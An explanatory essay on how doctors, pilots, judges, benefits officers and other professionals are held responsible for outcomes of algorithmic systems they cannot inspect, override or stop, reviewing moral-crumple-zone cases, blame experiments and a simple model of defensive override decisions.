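# Responsibility without control: how answering for algorithmic decisions affects professionals

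## What it means to be responsible without being in control

Responsibility without control means having to answer for an outcome without being able to inspect, change or stop the system that largely produces it. Doctors, judges, caseworkers, benefits officers and engineers can be in this position when an organisation brings in software that scores, ranks, recommends or acts, and leaves a named person to answer for the result. The position is older than machine learning. Airline pilots and nuclear plant operators have been in it, as were the branch managers whom the British Post Office held liable for shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting system.

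Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. If a patient with sepsis goes into shock, the doctor in charge must decide how much fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Specialists disagree about the right balance. Researchers at Imperial College London built a system called AI Clinician to recommend the doses. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) used this system to work out what the doctor would be responsible for. It was then a prototype, and no ward yet followed its advice.

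The software reads 48 features of the patient's electronic record and recommends a range of doses for each four-hour window. It learned from the outcomes of thousands of earlier patients, with the goal of preventing deaths. The doctor sees the patient, the record and the recommendation, and makes the final decision, but cannot see how the software reached the recommendation or change that process once it is under way.

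Some of the errors are easy to predict. Patients lose fluid in ways that no one can record electronically, so the software may recommend more fluid for someone who visibly has too much. It may accept an implausible blood result that a doctor would attribute to a spoiled sample. Its model also ignores the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden jumps in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

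The waterlogged patient is the easy case, because the doctor can see the mistake. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for cases where nothing at the bedside reveals it. The doctor can take the time to work out the treatment independently, in which case the software adds little, or accept the advice without checking it and be responsible for a judgement that came from someone else's software.

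### Legal, organisational and moral responsibility

If a patient dies, asking whether the doctor is responsible can mean several things. Legal responsibility is what a court can impose. Organisational responsibility is what an employer assigns and managers can hold staff to account for. Moral responsibility depends on whether a person's relation to their own conduct makes them deserve praise or blame for it. As Habli and colleagues point out, a person can be morally responsible without being legally liable, and vice versa.

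Legal responsibility tends to fall on whoever was closest to the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses the term "liability sink" for the frontline clinician, safety driver or remote operator who carries the legal burden of a wider failure, often because that person is the easiest to sue.

*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes how staff who decide with algorithmic support usually keep final responsibility for their decisions, but in most cases have no say in whether or how the organisation uses the software. Managers may also expect them to decide faster than before and to check recommendations they only partly understand.

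Being responsible for an outcome differs from merely causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame.

Conversely, people can receive much of the blame for an outcome they did almost nothing to cause. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control room whose automated alarm detects faults so much better than the operator that a rational operator who wants to keep expected costs down should always do what it indicates. The operator then only carries out the action prescribed for each signal, and their causal responsibility in the analysis is zero. The law may still hold them fully responsible when the alarm is wrong.

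Felt responsibility is how responsible a person judges themselves to be. It may differ from the responsibility that the law, their employer or the public assigns to them.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for moral responsibility, and both go back to Aristotle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the control condition requires that the action originate in the agent, so that it is up to them whether to do it. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that the agent be aware of what they are doing or bringing about.

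Each condition has a qualification that matters for professionals. According to Habli and colleagues, loss of control does not excuse someone if it came from recklessness, and ignorance does not excuse them if it came from negligence. A doctor who never tried to learn what a dosing tool leaves out cannot use the tool's opacity as an excuse.

The sepsis doctor meets both conditions for the final choice, because they know they are accepting or rejecting a recommendation and are free to do either. The doctor does not fully meet either condition for the recommendation itself. Habli and colleagues therefore treat the final choice as only part of the question of responsibility. They add that nobody else fully meets the conditions either, because the developers and safety engineers cannot foresee every situation that will arise when the software is used on a ward.

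One standard account defines control as the ability to have done otherwise. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that responsibility requires this ability. In his example, Jones is considering an action, and Black will make him do it if he shows any sign of holding back. Jones goes ahead unprompted, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons.

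Critics reply that Black needs some way of knowing in advance what Jones will do. If Black can know this because determinism is true, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not accept that Jones is responsible. If nothing settles Jones's choice in advance, perhaps he could have done otherwise. The dispute is unresolved, and a similar question arises in practice. Suppose a benefits officer stops a payment on a computer's instruction, and a supervisor would have reversed any refusal. The officer's lack of authority is a good excuse if the instruction was the only reason for stopping the payment, but Frankfurt's reasoning suggests that it is a poor excuse if the officer wanted to stop the payment anyway.

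The two conditions also underlie human oversight, in which a person's job is to check an automated system's output and step in when it is wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) defines it by its aim of reducing risk sufficiently, and notes that the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that a human overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes being able to stay attentive, so an overseer lacks it if watching a fleet of vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

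Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three items together are enough for moral responsibility. On their account, an organisation that takes away an overseer's power or knowledge weakens both the safeguard and the case for blaming the overseer.

### Three deficits

"Lack of control" covers situations that need different remedies, so it helps to separate three deficits.

A person has an inspection deficit when they cannot find out how the system produced its output. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people working with drone swarms in emergencies, gives the example of an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category they could not check.

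A refusal deficit is the lack of real authority to override, that is, to make a decision that departs from the system's output. The rules may not grant this authority, or managers may ignore or punish anyone who uses it even when the rules allow it.

A stopping deficit means that the person cannot prevent the output from taking effect, for example because the letter has already gone out or the vehicle is moving too fast for anyone to react. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or acting in a workplace that disregards the human's actions by default.

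The inspection deficit undermines the knowledge condition, and the refusal and stopping deficits undermine the control condition. These deficits can occur separately. A clearer explanation would help the sepsis doctor, who is free to refuse the dose. It would do little for an official who understands why a demand is wrong but has no power to withdraw it.

The table shows where four people fall on this scheme. The first three rows describe common arrangements, which vary between hospitals, courts and agencies. The last describes a simulation from *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), in which volunteers watched over an autonomous delivery drone and an AI system blocked some of their options.

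| Who answers | Inspecting the output | Refusing it | Stopping its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with an AI reading | Sees the scan and the software's marks, usually not the reasons for them | Can disagree in the report, if the workload leaves time to look properly | Can hold back a signature; after that, can only correct the report |
| Bail judge with a risk score | Sees the score; how the tool weighs its inputs may or may not be public | Usually has full legal authority to depart from it | Can often revisit an order, but cannot withdraw the tool from the courts |
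| Benefits officer with an automated flag or debt | Sees the result, often not the data matching behind it | Depends on the office: some officers can reverse it, others can only pass it on | Often cannot, where letters and deductions go out automatically |
| Drone overseer in the simulation by Faas and colleagues | Sees video, sensor readings and which actions the AI has greyed out as unsafe | Has seven seconds to pick an action still available or reject all six; cannot restore a greyed-out one | Rejecting everything does not resolve the emergency, and in the last trial every action ends in a crash |

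The judge has the most formal authority of the four to reject an algorithm's recommendation, and the benefits officer probably has the least. But formal authority is a poor guide to what professionals do in practice, because a radiologist with a long queue of scans may reject recommendations less often than the rules allow.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Whereas the car part protects a human, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

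One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. The protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the plane up, also switched off. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it. At one point one pilot was pushing forward while another was pulling back, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

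When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

The French investigators listed poor system feedback and insufficient training alongside the crew's mistakes. Elish found that American news outlets opened their coverage with the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about icing in these tubes and had started replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

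Elish traces the pattern to regulation as well as headlines. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that definition, the autopilot on Flight 447 did not malfunction, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

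The pilots did have some control. They had authority to fly the plane and, for a while, enough height to recover, and Elish accepts that they had the information they needed to react. But she argues that the design and years of mostly monitoring had left them poorly prepared to use that control. How much blame someone with such reduced control deserves is a moral question that the case history does not settle.

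Blame for the 2009 Paris-Rio crash shifted after the first headlines. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. The appeal court's presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Airbus said it would appeal.

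Elish draws on case histories, official reports and press coverage, mainly American. These show that public accounts can emphasize operator error over design, maintenance and management, even when all of them contributed. They cannot show how often this happens, because she chose cases to develop an idea rather than sampling accidents. She does not claim new findings about what caused the accidents, and she does not address theories of legal liability.

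She also gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, a newspaper blamed the computer in its headline. The machine's operators had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer before the story broke. Perhaps people who have a little control attract more blame than people who have none, but one counterexample is weak evidence for that.

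Her discussion of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to tell fair blame from unfair blame. A self-driving test car failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with her bicycle, and killed her. The Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

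She was partly at fault, but a person can be negligent and still carry other people's share of the blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was visually distracted throughout the trip. According to Newsday, the NTSB also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

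Later research supports part of this idea with more rigorous methods. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people blamed humans for crashes even when automation shared control or limited the chance to intervene. In one study, people assigned responsibility even to the occupants of fully automated vehicles, partly because they expected occupants to foresee possible harm. These studies measure onlookers' judgments, so they don't show how being responsible without control affects the person in that position.

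### Four hypotheses about the person in the position

Four effects are plausible, and each is a hypothesis to test.

- People who cannot inspect a system may become overconfident in it, treating its output as objective and no longer doing their own checking.
- People who find that intervening changes nothing, or brings punishment, may stop questioning the system at all, which is learned passivity.
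- People who must defend their decisions may put a system to legitimising use, citing its output to justify what they had decided, or wanted, on other grounds.
- People who could not prevent a harm may still feel shame over it, or moral distress at having judged what was right and been unable to do it.

The psychological effects of responsibility without control may depend partly on how others respond. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that military operators can suffer moral injury, a lasting psychological harm, when society blames them for an incident and ignores the wider system that made it possible. This account of how the harm could arise still needs evidence from operators themselves.

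Lack of control may not be the main cause of any of these effects. Someone with 60 cases to close by evening will check less, even if they can inspect the software. A manager who punishes dissent can make staff passive without any software being involved, and a vague law can lead officials to rely on any document that might protect them. Reactions to the same kind of tool also differ. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which criminal justice staff avoided new software where they could and relied on their own judgement, and other work in which people with little say accepted automated decisions without question. To separate control from these other causes, a study has to change what people can inspect, refuse or stop while keeping workload, management and rules the same.

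## When people feel responsible for what a machine did

In a model of blame that Malle and colleagues proposed in 2014, people who notice a harm first work out who caused it. If nobody intended the harm, they then consider whether each person involved should have prevented it and whether they could have. People can apply the same reasoning to themselves, asking whether they caused the outcome, knew enough to see it coming and could have acted differently. Their answers may be wrong, which is one reason felt responsibility can differ from actual control.

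A machine complicates each of these judgements. It adds another possible cause, as when a doctor orders a dose that software chose. It can hide the signs of a mistake, so the doctor cannot tell whether a more careful person would have noticed. It can also show the doctor options that would not have changed the outcome.

Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) studied self-blame using a mushroom-identification app in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*. Online volunteers used the app's advice to sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and inedible ones. They then imagined giving a friend a mushroom that the app had wrongly classified as edible, which made the friend ill. In the second of two experiments, 501 people rated blame on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave themselves 4.74, the AI 4.63 and the developers 4.27. The difference between their ratings for themselves and the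 AI was not significant.

People who thought they could have spotted the error blamed themselves more, but the correlation was weak (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). How much people blamed the AI was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves (0.01), so there was little sign that they blamed the AI to excuse themselves.

Showing people why the app had classified a mushroom as it did made little difference to how they assigned blame. In the first experiment, with 410 people, visual explanations reduced blame for the AI but did not significantly change self-blame. The second experiment found no significant effect on either. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) likewise found that simple explanations did not change how much onlookers blamed a system's users, unless the explanations revealed obvious discrimination.

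### When software removes the choice

In their drone simulation, Faas and colleagues varied how many options people had and kept the rest of the task the same. Each of the 274 volunteers watched ten 40-second flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Depending on the group, the AI left six, four, two or one of the six actions available and greyed out the rest. In the first nine flights, it never removed the correct action. The tenth always ended in a crash, although some actions looked plausible.

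Afterwards, the volunteers rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with one available action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another.

People with only one available action also saw a weaker link between their conduct and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. The groups differed most on responsibility and least on knowledge. The difference in knowledge is odd, since everyone saw the same kind of video and sensor readings. Perhaps people pay less attention to the reasons for a decision when they have no decision to make.

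Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

The group with only one available action also decided faster and more accurately. The accuracy gain was built into the design, because the only available button was the right one in the first nine flights. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy, so the AI's help improved performance only when it left a single option.

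In the final flight, nobody in any group could have saved the drone. How responsible people felt therefore seems to have depended more on whether they appeared to have a choice than on whether they could change the outcome. However, people with several options had made more mistakes in the earlier flights, so some may have been thinking of crashes they really had caused.

The group with one action could also reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Having this formal veto did not make them feel as responsible as the other groups did.

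*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a different experiment, which found a more gradual pattern in the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. This feeling was strongest with the most options, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one. Feeling in control may depend on how many options there are, while feeling responsible may depend mainly on having more than one.

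### When the teammate is an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that working with an AI can increase the responsibility people assign to the human. Participants read about a team processing loans at a bank, made up of either two people or a human and an AI. They read that an internal investigation had found either a serious or a minor error by the team, but did not learn which member was at fault. They used sliders to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two members.

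| Study and sample | Whose share participants judged | The team's error | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Their own | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people) | An employee's | Falsified client finances | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 (same sample) | An employee's | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296 people) | Their own | Loans clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
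| 4 (601 people) | An employee's | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 (same sample) | Their own | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The increase ranged from 7 to about 14 points (the paper gives two slightly different means for one group). It appeared even when participants imagined themselves in the team and could easily blame the software. The first study is the weakest evidence for this, because its effect was small and people paired with an AI still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

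Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human seems to be the one free to decide. In the second study, the human's share of responsibility rose by 12 points on average, and participants' ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of those points. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have made their ratings fit their earlier answers. Neither seeing less of a mind in the AI nor feeling that it threatened one's own worth accounted for the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis beforehand.

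*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants. People attributed moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's, which is closer to ordinary excuse-making than what the bank studies found. The results may differ because participants in the bank studies had less to excuse. Nyilasy and colleagues gave them no sign that they had personally done anything wrong, so they may have found it easier to accept a larger share of responsibility.

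### Why the results point in opposite directions

In the drone study, Faas and colleagues kept the machine and removed choices from the human. In the bank study, Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human teammate with a machine and left it unclear what either one could have done. Participants in the bank study were not told that the software restricted them, so they could assume that the human had been free to question a loan.

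Both results make sense if people assign responsibility to whoever seemed free to decide. A volunteer with one button can reasonably think that the system made the decision. A loan officer working with an AI cannot reasonably say the same if they appear to be the only one with discretion. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if the scenario described the human as bound by procedure, but they have not tested this.

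The way the researchers measured responsibility may also matter. In the drone study, people rated each party on a separate scale, so they could hold everyone highly responsible. In the bank studies, every point taken from the AI went to the human, so someone who thinks software can never be responsible had to give the human all the points, even if they thought the human did very little.

There is some evidence that the way blame is measured affects the results. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants also tended to blame the company involved less when they had to divide the blame, but not when they rated each party separately. Some of the increase in the bank studies could therefore come from the sliders. Repeating those studies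 with a separate scale for each party would show how much.

### An override that exists only on paper

Suppose a bank's policy lets a loan officer overrule its credit model, but a manager reverses every override. The drone study predicts that an officer who knows this will feel less responsible for a bad loan. The officer is like the volunteers who could reject the only available action but could not resolve the emergency that way.

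The bank studies predict that an officer who has never tried to override the model, or who cannot tell who contributed what to the decision, will feel more responsible than they would with a human colleague. The officer might therefore feel less responsible after learning that overrides do not work, though neither study followed anyone through that change.

Onlookers may judge the officer more harshly because the override exists. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blamed a human more when an autonomous machine had a manual mode, even if the human had no time or ability to use it (*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, 2024).

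*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes one of these experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic. Those who learned that the car had a manual mode condemned its owner more. They still considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but the gap was smaller than when the car had no manual mode. The researchers found similar patterns for a surgical robot, software that read X-rays and a stock-picking program.

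People tend to put most of the blame on the driver when a partly automated car crashes. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people about a car that suddenly handed control to the driver just before a crash. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but they did not hold the driver less responsible or shift responsibility to the manufacturer. They blamed drivers about equally whether their minds had wandered or they had chosen to use the entertainment system.

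People do not always blame the human more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied crashes in cars under shared control. When only one driver, human or machine, made an error, participants blamed that driver more. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more, which fits the moral crumple zone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people judged either a human or a machine driver, and those who judged the machine assigned more blame for the same mistakes. However, participants in that study did not have to divide blame between a machine and a human who might have intervened.

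An officer whose override exists only on paper could therefore feel less responsible while customers and managers hold the officer more responsible. These experiments do not show whether the officer would eventually agree with them.

### The sense of agency under automation

Some researchers have studied whether automation changes how people experience their own actions, before they have time to reflect on blame. They distinguish the feeling of agency, an immediate and often unnoticed sense of "I did that", from the judgement of agency, which people make afterwards when asked whether they caused an outcome.

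Many researchers use intentional binding to measure the feeling of agency without asking people about it. If someone presses a key and a tone follows, the two events usually seem closer together in time than they were. Researchers ask people to estimate the delay and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used this method in a simulated flight. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, had to avoid other planes. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level, the computer took over one more of these steps, until participants only watched.

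At each higher level, participants gave longer estimates of the delay between engaging the command and seeing its result, and lower ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures correlated closely, but the comparison used only four data points per person. At the highest level, participants also estimated the delay from a light and a sound instead of their own button press, so that level differed from the others in more than the amount of control.

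Automation can strengthen the sense of agency as well as weaken it. In Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, people used a joystick to follow a moving target. Their sense of agency grew as the computer helped more, and began to decline only above 90 percent automation. People may keep feeling in control while they are still acting and the help improves their performance. In the flight task, by contrast, the computer took over the decision early.

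In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found that people's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of it. In their second experiment, pressing a key made a computer say "left" or "right", and a game character then moved in that direction to win or lose points. In data from 47 people, the researchers found binding between the key press and the computer's words, but not between the words and the character's movement. Yet when people had chosen the direction themselves, they mostly judged that they had caused the movement.

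By this measure, people who instruct a machine may not immediately feel that they produced the result, but may accept on reflection that they did. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers should encourage such reflection. Their evidence on harm is limited, though, because participants who could choose almost always chose to win points.

The implicit and explicit measures also diverged in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025). According to the study's preprint, military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The implicit measure of agency rose in the morally difficult trials, while the cadets' explicit sense of responsibility fell when they worked with an AI.

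Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency at all. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* points to methodological flaws in the early studies and to later studies that found similar binding without any intended action. According to *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, binding can also occur when people watch someone else act. One alternative explanation is that events seem closer together in time whenever people believe one caused the other.

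If that is right, the flight experiment still suggests that automation weakens the perceived link between an action and its effect, but it would not show that people felt less free or less guilty. *It's Not My Fault* reports weaker binding after monetary losses, so weaker binding after a harm may reflect the bad result as well as a lack of control.

*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that people who are asked directly may give the answer they think the researcher wants. A volunteer who sees five of six buttons greyed out can probably guess that the study is about control.

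### From volunteers to professionals

Most participants in these studies were lay people with nothing at stake, and the scenarios, including those about loan officers and a poisoned friend, were imaginary. Professionals are trained to see the decision as theirs, and some could lose a licence over it. That might make a doctor feel responsible even when the software leaves only one real option. Years of approving a system's output could instead make a professional feel less responsible. The experiments therefore give little indication of the size of either effect in a hospital or benefits office.

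Feeling responsible does not necessarily make people intervene. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating the vehicle. But their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

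## How fear of blame changes the decision

Professionals who think the software is wrong may still have a reason to follow its advice, because they can point to the advice if it turns out to be bad but would bear the blame alone for rejecting good advice. A small model shows when this difference in blame is large enough to change a decision.

### The override threshold

Let p be the professional's estimate of the probability that the system's output is wrong. Let F be the penalty the professional personally faces for following a wrong output, and O the penalty for overriding a right one. A penalty could be a lawsuit, a reprimand or a bad headline. We assume for now that correct decisions carry no penalty.

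Someone who follows the output makes a mistake with probability p, so their expected penalty is p × F. Someone who overrides it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so their expected penalty is (1 − p) × O. Overriding is the safer choice for the professional when (1 − p) × O is smaller than p × F, which rearranges to:

p > O / (O + F)

The right-hand side is the override threshold. With equal penalties it is 0.5, so the professional overrides whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If O is three times F, the threshold rises to 0.75. Suppose F is 1, O is 3, and a doctor thinks a recommendation is 60 percent likely to be wrong. The expected penalty is 0.6 for following it and 1.2 for overriding it, so a doctor who wants to avoid blame will follow it despite believing it is probably wrong.

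Fear of blame can also lead a doctor to reject advice that is probably right. If F, the penalty for following wrong advice, is three times O, the penalty for overriding right advice, the threshold for overriding falls to a 25 percent chance of error. A recommendation that is 30 percent likely to be wrong then has an expected penalty of 0.9 times O for following and 0.7 times O for overriding. Penalties could be weighted this way where colleagues look down on people who rely on software. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even though other people's opinions of them had no effect on their pay.

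The same formula gives the best threshold for the patient if the harm from each mistake replaces the penalty for it. A decision is defensive when the professional's threshold and the patient's lead to different choices and the professional makes the choice that is safer for themselves. If both mistakes would harm the patient equally, the patient's threshold is 0.5, and a doctor with a threshold of 0.75 decides defensively whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.75. A high threshold is not always defensive, because overriding good advice sometimes does far more harm than following bad advice.

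A mistake brings a penalty only if someone notices it, so F and O depend on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the punishment. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of stress in the profession, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. Such a record makes it easier to show later that a radiologist dismissed a correct warning, which raises O.

Overriding can also take effort even when it is right, for instance if it requires a written explanation. If c is that effort, measured in the same units as the penalties, the threshold becomes (O + c) / (O + F). With both penalties at 10 and c at 2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

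### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied one source of these penalties in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. More than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. The radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case, and in the other missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment.

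The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI makes mistakes. These are the reported results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About one-third |
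| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but seemed slightly less to blame when the AI missed it too and much more to blame when the AI found it.

The 75 is the penalty for overriding a correct warning, and the 50 is the penalty for following a wrong all-clear. Because these are different decisions, the two figures can't be used together in the formula as O and F to give a threshold of 0.6. Finding the threshold for either output also requires the penalty for reporting a bleed that isn't there, which these results do not include.

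Suppose that penalty is 10, on the same scale. For a warning, O is 75 and F is 10, so the threshold is 0.88. For an all-clear, O is 10 and F is 50, so the threshold is 0.17. A radiologist guided only by these penalties would accept a warning that was 85 percent likely to be false, but reject an all-clear that was 20 percent likely to be wrong. In both cases, fear of blame would lead the radiologist to report too many bleeds.

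Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes a similar pressure in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He thinks this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree, which leads to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients. False alarms can also do direct harm. For example, a stroke patient wrongly thought to have a brain bleed might not be given t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots.

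The effect of disclosing error rates depends on which rate jurors hear. When they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, they became more forgiving of a radiologist who had agreed with one. In the example above, this lowers F from 50 to about 33 and raises the threshold for rejecting an all-clear from 0.17 to 0.23. A radiologist who dismisses a warning would benefit more if jurors knew how often warnings are false. Bernstein says people had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI once they knew it makes mistakes.

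### Reading the scan twice

In 2026 the group published a follow-up in Nature Health that tested the same brain-bleed case on 282 new mock jurors. The AI correctly marked the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the jurors read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the other half read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it.

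In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7 percent) in the single-reading group sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) in the double-reading group. The double-reading figure is close to the 56 percent in the earlier experiment when the radiologist used no AI.

The radiologist in the double-reading version looked at the scan an extra time and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the experiment cannot show which of these influenced the jurors. The researchers did not test cases where the AI also misses the abnormality, so double reading may not protect a radiologist in those cases (AJMC, 2026).

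Even a fall of 22 percentage points may barely change a defensive decision. If O drops from 75 to 53 and the invented penalty for a false alarm stays at 10, the threshold for dismissing a warning falls only from 0.88 to 0.84. Missing a bleed is still much more dangerous for the radiologist than raising a false alarm, so reporting a bleed remains the safer choice.

### When the advice departs from standard care

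Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to push doctors away from AI. Courts tend to favour standard care, so a doctor who followed unusual advice from software would take a legal risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including doctors. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide a case, so the doctors' views served as a proxy for the experts' views.

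Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's recommendation and doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German adults |
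|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors who read about an accepted nonstandard dose, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected a standard recommendation from the AI than of one who accepted it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they gave equivalent ratings to doctors who accepted and rejected it. In the model, O exceeds F when the software recommends what most doctors would do. The two are about equal when its advice is unusual, so fear of blame gives the doctor little reason to prefer either choice.

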